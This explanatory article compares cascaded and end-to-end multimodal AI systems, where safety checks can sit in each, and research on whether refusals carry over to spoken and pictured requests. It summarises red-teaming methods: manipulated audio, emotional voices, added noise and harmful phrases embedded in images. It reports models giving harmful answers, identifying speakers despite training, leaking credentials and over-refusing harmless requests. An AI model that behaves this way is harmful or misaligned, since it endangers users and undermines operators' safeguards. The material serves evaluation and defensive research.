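# Where Safety Checks Belong in Cascaded and End-to-End Multimodal AI Systems

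## What are cascaded and end-to-end systems, and where can a safety check sit?

A multimodal AI system accepts speech, images or video as well as typed text. Engineers build such systems in two main ways. A cascaded pipeline, or cascade, is a chain of separate models in which the first turns speech or an image into text and a text model then answers that text. An end-to-end model takes in the sound or pixels directly and answers without first producing a written transcript or caption. The difference matters for safety because developers worked out most of their protections on written text. They train models to refuse harmful requests and add checks, which are components outside the answering model that inspect an input or output and can block it. A cascade always contains text to which these protections apply, but an end-to-end model may not.

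Cascaded systems came first. Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and ChatGPT's early voice mode were all cascaded, according to *Cascaded to End-to-End*, a short perspective paper by He, Qi and colleagues for a 2024 NeurIPS workshop. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini then began to process audio directly. The older design is still in use. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* offers a chained pipeline alongside the company's newer speech models.

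### One spoken request, two routes

Suppose someone asks a voice assistant whether it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow. In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser first transcribes the recording. A text model then receives only the words "Will it rain in Lisbon tomorrow?", as if the user had typed them. It writes an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The transcription step discards intonation, accent, a second voice in the room and street noise.

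In their survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025) call the cascade a strong baseline for many tasks, but point out that errors compound from one model to the next and that running several models in series takes time.

An end-to-end model processes the same four seconds of speech differently. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the steps in one such model. Software first resamples the recording to 16,000 values a second and converts it into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. The spectrogram has one column for every 10 milliseconds, or 400 in total. An encoder, a neural network that turns audio into vectors (lists of numbers), then compresses the time axis sixteenfold, producing 25 vectors, one for every 160 milliseconds of speech.

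A projector converts those vectors into a form that the backbone can use. The backbone is the text language model around which engineers build the system, and its input must be the kind of vector that it assigns to pieces of written words. In the small open model of the *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026), the projector is a network of just two layers. The projected audio vectors replace a run of placeholder positions in the backbone's input. The backbone then processes text and sound as one sequence, and the system takes in the question about Lisbon without writing it down.

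Qwen3.5-Omni splits the rest of the work between two parts, a "Thinker" that produces the answer as text and a "Talker" that starts turning it into speech before the text is finished. The team's theoretical figures for a single user put the first sound at 235 milliseconds after the input in the smaller version and 435 milliseconds in the larger one. This speed is a large part of the design's appeal, but it also makes checking awkward.

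Cascaded and end-to-end systems can have parts in common. MiniMind-O uses the frozen encoder of an existing speech recogniser, SenseVoice. The audio encoder in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) started out as part of Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser. A typical end-to-end model therefore contains much of a speech recogniser, but not the final step that writes the words out.

### Continuous features and discrete tokens

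Qwen3.5-Omni and MiniMind-O feed the backbone continuous features, which are vectors that can take any value, so fine differences in the sound can pass through. The other method uses discrete audio tokens. A tokeniser compares each short stretch of sound with a fixed, learned list of patterns, called a codebook, and passes on only the number of the nearest entry. Speech then reaches the backbone as a sequence of symbols from a finite set, just as text does.

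GLM-4-Voice, a spoken chatbot from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, compresses speech drastically. *GLM-4-Voice* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports a rate of 12.5 tokens, or 175 bits, a second. Each token carries 14 bits, enough to pick one entry out of 16,384. The question about Lisbon becomes 50 tokens, or 700 bits. The developers added the speech tokens to the vocabulary of an existing text model and continued its training on speech and text together.

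Moshi, an earlier conversational model, uses more bits. According to *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025), it also works at 12.5 steps a second, but each step carries eight tokens from codebooks of 2,048 entries. Each token takes 11 bits, so a step takes 88 bits and the four-second question takes 4,400.

How the tokeniser learned its codebook determines what information the extra bits carry. Arora and colleagues distinguish phonetic tokens, which correspond roughly to speech sounds and lose much of the speaker's identity, from audio codec tokens, which come from compression software and keep enough detail to rebuild the recording. Later processing can also remove information. The pipeline in *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) merges identical neighbouring tokens, then combines frequent sequences into single symbols. Merging identical neighbours loses the duration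 of each sound, as Arora and colleagues note, so a drawled word and a clipped one can end up identical. Some models, such as HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni, give the backbone both continuous features and discrete tokens as separate streams.

Discrete audio tokens are of limited use to a safety check because they represent sound as codebook numbers, not words. A guard model (a trained model that labels content as safe or unsafe) can't interpret these numbers if it was trained only on written language.

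Image systems fall into the same two types. In a cascade, a captioning model describes the picture in words, or text-recognition software copies out any writing in it, and a text model answers from the result. In an end-to-end model, a vision encoder turns regions of the picture into vectors, and a projector places them in the backbone's input. MiniMind-O uses the same placeholder mechanism for pictures as for sound.

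End-to-end systems replaced cascaded ones earlier and more completely for images than for speech. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) plausibly attributes this to verbal descriptions rarely being precise enough for ordinary visual tasks. A transcript of a spoken question usually contains the whole question, but a caption of a photograph leaves out most of what the image shows, and the captioner has to choose what to mention before knowing the question.

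### The risks He and colleagues foresaw

The 2024 workshop paper has only two pages of argument, but it was early to raise two concerns that recur in later work. The first is that a voice carries clues to identity, age, sex, ethnicity, mood and health, and a model with direct access to it could use them without being asked, for instance by steering a job-seeker towards stereotypical work. The second is attacks through manipulated audio. In a cascade, a manipulated recording can at most make the recogniser write down the wrong words, so He and colleagues reason that the attack is no more powerful than a written one. In an end-to-end model, an unbroken mathematical path runs from the waveform to the answer, so an attacker can adjust the sound to change the answer directly.

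This second argument is about architecture, and the workshop paper contains no experiment to support it. The argument's bound is also looser than it may sound, since under "no worse than a written attack" an attacker can still use any written attack.

The 2025 version, for the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, tests the worry about information on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-Audio. In one study, the researchers collected recordings of 12 public figures from videos newer than GPT-4o's training data and discarded every clip whose speaker GPT-4o could name from the transcript alone. On the remaining clips, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 11.5% for the poet Ocean Vuong to 100% for Donald Trump. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to decline requests to identify speakers, but with the researchers' system prompts (standing instructions from an operator), it declined at most 16.1% of them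 for any speaker.

A second study played the models 43 synthetic voices, all speaking the same sentence about being a great construction worker, and asked whether to promote the speaker. GPT-4o recommended promoting 13 of the 20 male voices (65%) and 8 of the 23 female voices (34.8%), so the gap depends on a handful of voices. Gemini showed almost no difference, Qwen2-Audio favoured the female voices, and some variants of the scenario showed less bias or none. The finding that the answer varied with the voice is more secure. A cascade that transcribed all 43 recordings correctly would have given its text model 43 identical inputs.

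He and colleagues therefore argue for the principle of least privilege, a rule from computer security that each component should have only the access its job requires. A pronunciation tutor needs the sound, but an assistant that carries out spoken commands probably doesn't, so a cascade may be enough for it. They also suggest intermediate options, such as a model that relies mainly on the token layers carrying the meaning of speech and uses the acoustic layers only for tasks that need them. The proposal places protection at the transcription step, which withholds information before any check has to judge anything. This is a good argument against default access to the voice, but it helps much less when the words themselves are harmful, because they pass through transcription intact.

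### Five places for a check

Between the user's microphone or camera and the reply, there are five kinds of material that a check could inspect.

| Material | Cascade | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sound or image | Present | Present |
| Transcript or caption of the request | Present; the text model answers exactly this | Absent unless the operator adds a recogniser or captioner |
| Internal activations | Present in each model of the chain | Present in the encoder, projector and backbone |
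| Answer text | Present, and can be complete before any sound exists | Present in most designs, often only just ahead of the sound |
| Generated sound or image | Present | Present |

**Raw input** exists in every system, but a check at this point must be able to process audio or images. The check can remove the sensitive part of an input and let the rest through, instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. For example, according to a report cited by He and colleagues, software blurred faces in photographs before they reached GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model.

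The two designs differ most in how the operator gets a transcript. A cascade produces one as part of its normal operation, and the text model responds to that same transcript. OpenAI recommends the chained pipeline to developers who want to inspect each stage, and gives the example of running policy checks before the text agent responds. With an end-to-end model, the operator has to produce a transcript separately, usually by running a speech recogniser alongside the model.

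OpenAI offers such a recogniser in its Realtime API, the service through which developers use its speech-to-speech models. Transcription is off by default, and the documentation tells developers to treat the transcript as guidance rather than as a record of "precisely what the model heard". Transcription runs in parallel with the model's response, so OpenAI warns that the transcript may arrive before or after the response. An operator who wants a check on the transcript to prevent a response, not just cut it off, has to make the model wait for the check.

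OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) shows developers another way to get a transcript, which is to send the audio through the same speech model a second time with instructions to transcribe it. This avoids mismatches between two different speech recognisers. But the model still transcribes and answers in separate runs, and it may interpret an unclear word differently in each.

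**Internal activations** are the numbers that pass between a model's layers. Any neural network has them, but only someone who runs the model can read them, so most customers of a commercial service can't. They could be useful for checking an end-to-end model because they seem to contain some of the missing transcript. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) translated the intermediate states of speech models into their nearest vocabulary words and found the literal transcript emerging. Billa was studying how these models work and didn't build a safety check, so it remains an open question how reliably a check could use this information.

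**The answer text** is easy to check in a cascade, where the operator can hold it back from the speech synthesiser until it passes. End-to-end models differ in what text they generate. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on the predecessor of Qwen3.5-Omni, mentions safety filters that act on the Thinker's text before the Talker turns it into speech. Moshi generates a text stream in step with its own speech, but none for the user's speech. A few research models go directly from speech to speech and generate no text.

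Even where the text exists, there may be very little of it when the sound starts. GLM-4-Voice alternates between 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens, and needs only 10 of the speech tokens to begin playing. A check on the answer text would cover only 13 tokens, perhaps ten English words, before the user hears anything. Zeng and colleagues considered having the model finish its text answer before producing speech, but chose to alternate because of the delay. An operator who wants to check the full answer before the user hears it has to accept that delay.

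**Generated sound or images** are the last place to run a safety check, and the only place where the check covers what the user actually receives. A voice can convey things that its text doesn't, so the audio can be unsafe even if the text passes a check.

Some current products combine the two designs. GPT-Live, which has powered ChatGPT's voice feature since July 2026, is full-duplex (it can listen and speak at the same time) and passes harder work to a separate model in the background. Developers can connect their own text-based system as that second model. Such a product has an end-to-end model at the front and something like a cascade behind it. The operator can also inspect what passes between the two, but this misses any exchange that the voice model handles alone.

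### Refusing, blocking and counting

A system can stop a harmful request in two ways. The answering model may refuse because it was trained to, or a check outside the model may block the request or the answer, regardless of how the model would respond. Refusal is learned and can weaken when the same request arrives in an unfamiliar form. Blocking depends on what the check receives and how well it classifies that material.

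OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, distinguishes the models' safety training from system-level checks on inputs and outputs during the conversation. These checks can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. OpenAI switched them off for human testing before launch so that the findings would reflect only the training. Testing the complete product would have mixed the two effects, since a strong check can make a weak model look as safe as a strong model on its own.

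Almost every experiment on the subject uses two rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, whether plain or disguised, that get a harmful answer. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, a fault known as over-refusal.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful spoken requests and 100 harmless ones. It refuses 70 of the harmful requests, misunderstands 4 and gives irrelevant replies, and answers 26 harmfully, so its attack success rate is 26%. If the operator adds a check that catches 18 of those 26 answers, the rate for the whole system falls to 8%, although the model is no better at refusing than before. The model also refuses 4 of the harmless requests, a benign refusal rate of 4%. If the check wrongly blocks 3 more, 7 of the 100 harmless requests go unanswered, and a fair account of the system has to include all 7.

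The four misunderstood requests matter more than their number suggests, because they lower the attack success rate without any refusal. The same problem appeared when He and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio, which scored 0% on most speakers in the identification test. The model had given replies like "This is a rhombus" rather than refusing.

Their third case study shows why comparisons between speech and text need care. The researchers set up a workplace scenario in which the system prompt forbade the models to infer emotions, then played 174 clips of actors speaking neutral sentences in a happy or angry voice. GPT-4o refused 43.1% of the time. Given only the transcripts, it refused every time. The refusal may hold in text and fail in speech, but the transcripts were emotionally neutral by design and contained almost no evidence of emotion, so declining was also the easy answer. A cleaner test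 uses requests whose harm lies entirely in the words and presents the same words in both forms.

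## Do refusals learned from text carry over to spoken requests?

The strongest commercial models' refusals of plain harmful requests mostly carry over from text to speech. Among open models, the increase in harmful answers ranges from almost none to sixfold. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers synthesise speech from a written request and compare a model's answers to the two versions.

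OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports an early test of whether refusals carry over from text to speech. OpenAI converted its existing written safety tests to audio with its own speech synthesiser and played them to GPT-4o. A rule-based classifier then scored a transcript of each spoken answer. For avoiding unsafe answers, GPT-4o scored 0.99 in text and 1.0 in audio. For not over-refusing, it scored 0.89 in text and 0.91 in audio. The over-refusal scores matter because a model that refused every spoken request would score perfectly on avoiding unsafe answers. Because the text score for avoiding unsafe answers was already 0.99, the test had little room to show a small difference between text and audio, but it would have shown a large drop in refusals.

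OpenAI lists three limits of this method. The synthesiser may garble some written material, such as equations and code. Its clean speech may not represent real users, whose recordings contain varied intonation, background noise and other people talking. A transcript of the answer also leaves out any problems with the sound itself. To test part of the second limit, OpenAI compared its own three voices with 27 voices sampled from English speakers in many countries, and found no variation in when GPT-4o refused. The synthesiser produced all of these inputs, so the comparison tested different accents under the same recording conditions. During testing, OpenAI also saw what it calls anecdotal evidence of weaker safety when the audio was poor, noisy or full of echoes, or when someone interrupted the model.

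### Tests on real users' speech

When OpenAI launched GPT-Live in July 2026, it reported two new sets of safety tests designed for voice. One set used recordings from users who had agreed to share their conversations. OpenAI removed personal information, transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and scored it for safety. For the other set, it wrote difficult prompts based on its safety policies and converted them to synthetic speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the model behind the older Advanced Voice Mode. Higher scores mean safer responses.

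| Category | Real users: older model | Real users: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: older model | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

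GPT-Live-1 improved in every category on the synthetic prompts, but on the real recordings it did not improve on mental health, and its score on emotional reliance (users coming to depend on the model for emotional support) fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a drop OpenAI notes isn't statistically significant. The lack of improvement still matters because OpenAI built the real-user set around cases that the older model had handled badly, which should favour the newer model.

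The real and synthetic sets differ in content as well as voice, so the results don't establish that real voices are harder for the model. OpenAI says the real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and include persistent attempts to steer the model. What people said may therefore matter more than how they sounded. OpenAI also doesn't make clear whether the model received the recordings or only their transcripts. The scores include answers for which GPT-Live passed the work to another model in the background.

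Neither set has a typed counterpart, so these tests can't measure whether refusals carry over from text to speech. They do show that synthetic speech overstated safety in emotional conversations, which may never contain a single plainly forbidden request. On illicit behaviour, where refusal is a more natural response, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 on both sets.

### Twelve models and 246 requests

In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) directly compared typed and spoken requests on 12 models. They combined four public collections of harmful requests, removed duplicates and harmless entries, and kept 246 requests averaging 12 words. Google's speech synthesiser read each one in a neutral American voice. GPT-4o then graded the answers from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful), and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. They checked 180 of these grades against human judgement and found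 very close agreement.

The average attack success rate was 17.0% for typed requests and 21.5% for spoken ones. Results vary so much between models that these averages describe almost none of them. The last column gives each model's accuracy on a separate spoken quiz with four options per question, where random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Audio input | Typed (%) | Spoken (%) | Change (points) | Spoken quiz (%) |
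|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | Discrete | 29.8 | 20.7 | −9.1 | 3.3 |
| Spirit LM | Discrete | 56.1 | 27.2 | −28.9 | 9.7 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete | 18.7 | 19.5 | +0.8 | 52.5 |
| SALMONN | Continuous | 38.2 | 38.6 | +0.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous | 6.9 | 7.3 | +0.4 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous | 9.6 | 58.9 | +49.3 | 27.3 |
| DiVA | Continuous | 5.3 | 7.7 | +2.4 | 36.0 |
| Freeze-Omni | Continuous | 9.8 | 13.0 | +3.2 | 30.8 |
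| VITA-1.0 | Continuous | 12.6 | 41.5 | +28.9 | 29.9 |
| VITA-1.5 | Continuous | 12.6 | 14.6 | +2.0 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | Undisclosed | 0.8 | 3.3 | +2.5 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Undisclosed | 4.1 | 5.7 | +1.6 | 87.0 |

LLaMA-Omni answered about 24 of the 246 requests harmfully when they were typed and about 145 when they were spoken. For Qwen2-Audio, the counts were 17 and 18. Both models use the same version of OpenAI's Whisper as their encoder, so the encoder alone can't explain the difference. The median change across all 12 models is 1.8 points. LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 raise the average, while SpeechGPT and Spirit LM lower it.

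The paper gives two figures for GLM-4-Voice in speech. The figure is 19.5% in the main text and the detailed results by model, but 26.4% in the comparisons of voices and languages and in the baseline for the audio attacks. The headline average of 21.5% was calculated with 19.5%, since 26.4% would raise it to 22.1%, but this doesn't prove that 26.4% is the mistake.

The typed condition also has a flaw. Six of the models, including LLaMA-Omni and GPT-4o-Audio, required some audio with every request, so Peng and colleagues added a second of silence to the text. For these models, the study compares speech with text plus silence rather than text alone. Other experiments have found that even meaningless audio can change how often a model refuses.

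### Do discrete audio tokens preserve refusals?

From these results, Peng and colleagues conclude that discrete audio tokens, combined with training on interleaved speech and text, allow refusals to carry over "seamlessly" from text to speech. They consider continuous features a serious weakness unless developers correct for it. Their explanation for discrete tokens is plausible, since training could teach a model to treat speech and text tokens alike.

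The evidence is thin, though. Only three of the 12 models are known to use discrete tokens. Two of them, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, gave fewer harmful answers in speech than in text, but they also scored far below chance on the spoken quiz, and the researchers attribute the difference to poor performance with audio. That leaves GLM-4-Voice, whose typed and spoken rates are almost equal if the 19.5% figure is right. If 26.4% is right, the gap is 7.7 points, larger than for five of the seven models known to use continuous features.

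Those five models changed by no more than 3.2 points. VITA-1.0 and VITA-1.5 both use continuous features and the same general type of encoder, but the gap shrank from 28.9 points in the first version to 2.0 in the second. The developers changed both the backbone and the training, so this isn't a controlled comparison either, but VITA-1.5 does show that a model can have a small gap without discrete tokens. Comprehension may be a better predictor of the gap. All five models that scored above 40% on the spoken quiz changed by 2.5 points or less, again using the lower figure for GLM-4-Voice.

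### When misunderstanding looks like safety

Misunderstood requests lower the attack success rate, so they can hide a loss of refusals. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 typed requests harmfully. When the same requests are spoken, it understands only 60 and answers 24 of those harmfully. The attack success rate rises slightly, from 20% to 24%, but among the requests the model understood, it doubles from 20% to 40%.

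*Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared audio models with their text backbones. SALMONN-7B gave harmful answers to 24.0% of plain typed questions, against 40.0% for its backbone, Vicuna. But it also gave many irrelevant replies, and its safe answers began with much the same words as its harmful ones, so training on audio had not made it more cautious. Qwen2-Audio's safe answers, by contrast, were mostly explicit refusals.

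Spoken requests can appear more dangerous than typed ones by one measure and safer by another. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, tested ten models on 520 harmful requests, typed and spoken in six emotional tones. They measured how often a reply lacked a stock refusal phrase such as "I am sorry", and separately asked GPT-4o to judge whether the reply followed the request and gave harmful information. For SpeechGPT, switching from text to speech raised the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 8.9% to 29.6%, but lowered the share judged harmful from 19.0% to 15.1%.

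When requests were typed, more of SpeechGPT's replies were harmful (19.0%) than lacked a refusal phrase (8.9%), so some must have contained both a stock refusal and harmful material. When requests to SALMONN 7B were spoken instead of typed, the share of replies without a refusal phrase rose from 19.8% to 87.0%, but the share of harmful replies rose only from 23.7% to 28.1%. Most of the spoken requests therefore got neither a refusal nor much help. The model may not have understood them. Feng and colleagues didn't measure comprehension separately, but Yang and colleagues saw irrelevant replies from the same model family.

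The language of a request can also make a model look safer than it is. When Peng and colleagues translated their requests into nine other languages and synthesised the speech, the average attack success rate fell from 22.1% in English to between 6.5% (Russian) and 18.9% (Chinese). They suspect that the models had too little training data in those languages, so the low Russian figure is not good evidence of strong protection.

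*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) corrects for this by reporting attack success and refusal rates that take comprehension into account for Qwen2 and Phi-4 audio models. In its separate comparison of toxicity, Phi-4 tended to give more toxic replies to audio and Qwen2 to text, though the differences were small.

### Tone of voice and accompanying instructions

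In their emotion study, Feng and colleagues also show that a model's response to the same words can depend on how someone speaks them. They synthesised each request in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three intensities, producing 8,320 recordings. They included a recording only if at least three annotators agreed on its emotion and intensity.

MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.2% of typed requests, 3.3% of neutral spoken ones and 8.0% of angry ones. The rate reached 16.9% when the anger was strong. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate varied less, from 2.8% for angry speech to 4.8% for disgusted speech. The most dangerous emotion differed between models. In a cascade, accurate transcription would have removed the differences between emotions.

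Feng and colleagues also conclude that moderate emotion often produces the most harmful answers, but the evidence for this is weaker. It holds for five of the ten models, and in two of those, moderate emotion produced only one and five more harmful answers than the next intensity, out of 520 requests. Six models answered harmfully more often in speech than in text, and four less often. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, answered five of the 520 typed requests harmfully, but only one when a neutral voice spoke them.

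Other parts of the prompt may matter more than emotion. Yang and colleagues tested their models on 350 harmful questions, with five attempts at each. They typed the questions alone, then typed them with an instruction to give detailed steps, and finally played synthesised speech versions with the same written instruction. Qwen2-Audio answered harmfully in 6.6% of attempts with the typed questions alone, 10.9% with the instruction added, and 28.1% with the spoken questions and written instruction. The instruction therefore added about 4 percentage points, and the switch to speech added another 17. The text model that the researchers used as its backbone answered harmfully in 7.1% of attempts with the instruction.

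That is a much larger loss than the other studies found for the same model. In JALMBench, Qwen2-Audio went from 6.9% in text to 7.3% in speech, and in the emotion study it went from 2.3% to an average of 1.8%. The questions, judges and sampling settings all differ, so no single explanation is certain. The instruction to provide steps probably contributed, because it pushes the model towards answering. If so, a model may refuse a plain spoken request about as reliably as a typed one, but comply more readily in speech when something else in the prompt encourages it to.

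Yang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 69.1% for four open models on spoken questions, but this counts a question as a success if any of five attempts worked. Per attempt, the average is 51.4%. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed below 0.5% per attempt in every condition, but Google's service also had a safety filter, so it is unclear how much the model itself refused. The same uncertainty affects most outside tests of commercial systems.

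Yang and colleagues also paired typed questions with silence or random noise. For the older Qwen-Audio, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer differed from the text-only result by up to 32.6 percentage points. Silence barely changed SALMONN's results. The silent clip in JALMBench's typed condition may therefore have affected some models' results but not others'.

### Synthetic and recorded voices

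Researchers rely on synthetic speech partly because people don't like recording harmful requests. For *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) persuaded 52 researchers to record such requests in five languages, but only half agreed to have their recordings released. In a survey afterwards, 61.5% were uncomfortable releasing harmful material in their own voice. Many felt more responsible for words they had spoken than for words they had written, and some feared being recognised.

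Synthetic speech seems a reasonable substitute for human recordings when both are clean readings of the same sentences. Peng and colleagues had six people record all 246 requests, and the average attack success rate was 21.5%, compared with 22.1% for the default synthetic voice. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated four of their tests with human recordings and found average differences of about 3 points. Those tests concern emotion and background sounds in otherwise harmless requests, so they are better evidence for using synthetic speech in general than for using it to test refusals.

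Individual models can be sensitive to the voice even when the average across models changes little. Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate in JALMBench was 7.3% with the neutral synthetic voice and 7.2% with human recordings, but 15.4% with both the male and the female voice from the same synthesiser. Whether its rate for speech is close to its rate for text therefore depends on the voice. Synthesis itself can also affect models that judge audio. In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), replacing one turn of a harmless recorded dialogue with synthetic speech raised every judge's safety scores by 0.014 to 0.031, which is small compared with the range of the scores.

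A more serious limit is that these tests use written language, even when a person reads it aloud. *JALMBench*'s six volunteers read the same short sentences as the synthesiser. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), an experiment on models' internal activations, acknowledges the same problem with its 588 pairs of synthesised prompts. A model may do well on such material by treating the sound as a transcript, so a good result is weak evidence of how it would handle hesitant, rambling or emotional speech, or a request that emerges over several minutes of conversation. GPT-Live's improvement was least uniform in its real-user tests, which come closest to those conditions.

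### Results on newer models

*RedVox* covers eight models, including GPT-realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 and Google's open model Gemma 4. The share of plainly harmful answers ranged from 1.1% for GPT-realtime-2 to 21.9% for Voxtral, an open model from Mistral. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, also open, was close to the commercial systems at 3.4%. In most of the open models, harmful or borderline answers became more common when Savoldi and colleagues added silence or noise to a typed request, and even more common when a person spoke the harmful part. Qwen3-Omni was the exception for added sound, since only one type caused an increase.

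The study tests speech only in part, because volunteers recorded the harmful statement but the request that followed it (such as "Any advice on how to do it?") was typed. Savoldi and colleagues chose this format because models often misunderstand instructions given only in speech. Almost a third of the material concerns stereotypes, where the right response is often to disagree rather than refuse.

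*RedVox* is most useful for its separate category of answers that are "safe by accident", or harmless only because the model misunderstood. These made up 9.9% of GPT-realtime-2's answers, against 1.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 1.3% for Qwen3-Omni. Answers that were safe and showed understanding, which exclude accidental, borderline and harmful ones, made up 85.8% for GPT-realtime-2, 86.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 87.8% for Qwen3-Omni. GPT-realtime-2 gave the fewest harmful answers, but it doesn't lead on this stricter measure. It also misunderstood non-native English speakers more often.

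All eight models support the five languages tested. Plainly harmful answers rose from 5.1% in English to 10.0% in the other four languages, the reverse of the result in *JALMBench*. A model that understands a language but has had little safety training in it can do more harm than one that barely understands the language.

*VoxSafeBench* gives the strongest recent evidence that refusals carry over to speech. Wang and colleagues presented harmful requests as text, clean synthetic speech, and speech with varied voices and background sounds. When the requests were undisguised, all the open models and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of them, and refusal rates did not fall substantially from text to audio. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of the English requests in text and 92.1% in clean speech. Every request in this test was harmful, so the increase could reflect better recognition of harm or a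 greater readiness to refuse anything spoken.

The same study found that models often failed to protect passwords, card numbers and other credentials. To pass, a model had to avoid repeating, formatting or saving the credential, a strict standard given that the request already contained it. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 23.9% of the typed requests and 77.7% of the clean spoken ones. The other models that accepted text failed on at least two-thirds of the typed requests, so their failure rates had much less room to rise. Gemini 3 Flash identified 98.0% of the spoken English examples as sensitive when asked, but leaked the credentials in 88.8% of cases when told to process them, so misunderstanding can't explain its failures.

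## Do they carry over to images and video?

Refusals carry over to images less reliably than to speech. When researchers moved the harmful part of 972 typed requests into pictures, the average refusal rate of four open models fell by more than half, and two commercial models also refused much less often. Some of this drop may have occurred because the models failed to understand the pictures, or simply because an image was attached. Many models become more or less willing to refuse when the user attaches any image, even a blank one.

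Most of the evidence comes from still images. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that much of the research concerns vision-language models, which take in images and text. A video adds movement, an order of events and usually sound, so a harmful request can span several frames that each look harmless. Results from still images are weak evidence about video.

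### Three ways to put a request in a picture

A speech test can keep the words of a request the same, but a picture rarely means exactly what a sentence does. Researchers use three kinds of input, which differ in how much of the request a captioning model or text-recognition software could recover.

| Input | Harmless illustration | What a caption or text recognition restores |
|---|---|---|
| Words written in an image | A picture of the words "How to make a cake?", with the typed prompt "Describe the image" | The whole request, if the software reads the words |
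| A revealing picture with a neutral question | A photograph of a cake, with the typed question "How do I make this?" | The request, if the caption names the object |
| A picture and text that are harmful only together | A photograph of lilies, with the typed question "Would these suit a friend with two cats?" | The facts, but no openly harmful request |

The written cake question comes from *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which keeps the typed prompt fixed and puts a harmless or harmful instruction in the picture. Text recognition turns such a picture back into the kind of sentence developers use to train refusals.

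For the photograph of a cake, the result depends on the caption. "A chocolate cake" contains the missing word, while "a dessert on a table" only suggests it.

Lilies are poisonous to cats, so the right answer to the last question is a warning. If the caption mentions only "white flowers", the text model lacks the information it needs to give that warning. If the caption mentions lilies, the model still has to recognize the danger itself, because neither the caption nor the question contains anything that looks harmful. Li, Zhao and colleagues likewise distinguish threats carried by one type of input from those that arise when harmless-looking inputs combine.

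### The same request, typed and pictured

*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared typed and pictured versions of the same requests, both taken from *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write questions on 13 topics. For each question, they picked out the key phrase, made a picture of it, and reworded the question to refer to the picture. They made three versions of every picture: a generated scene, the phrase in black on white, and the scene with the phrase underneath.

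One of MMAligner's harmless examples has the phrase "inclusive economic growth in developing countries" at the bottom of a picture, and the typed text asks for strategies to achieve "this goal". The paper's other examples follow the same pattern, so text recognition could recover their missing phrases. The key phrase itself is harmful in eight of the 13 topics. Those eight topics contain 972 questions, the same number that Zhang and colleagues used.

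| Model | Refused when typed (%) | Refused with picture (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 41.56 | 0.62 | −40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30.35 | 4.01 | −26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.00 | 49.79 | −32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.23 | 49.28 | −26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 | −26.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 | −22.12 |

The average for the four open models fell from 57.5% to 25.9%. LLaVA-1.5 refused about 404 typed requests but only 6 pictured ones. The drop was smaller for the two commercial models, but each still refused at least 200 fewer requests when part of the request was in a picture.

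As in the speech tests, a model can fail to refuse without giving a harmful answer. When Liu and colleagues tested the same size of LLaVA-1.5 in 2023, its attack success rate for typed questions averaged only 11.4% across these eight topics. The two teams judged answers differently, but the gap is large enough to show that subtracting MMAligner's refusal rates from 100% doesn't give attack success rates.

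### Did the models understand the pictures?

Zhang and colleagues considered whether models answer the pictured version because it conveys the harmful intent less clearly and they don't recognise it. They ran two checks and concluded that the models did recognise the intent, but the safety mechanism failed.

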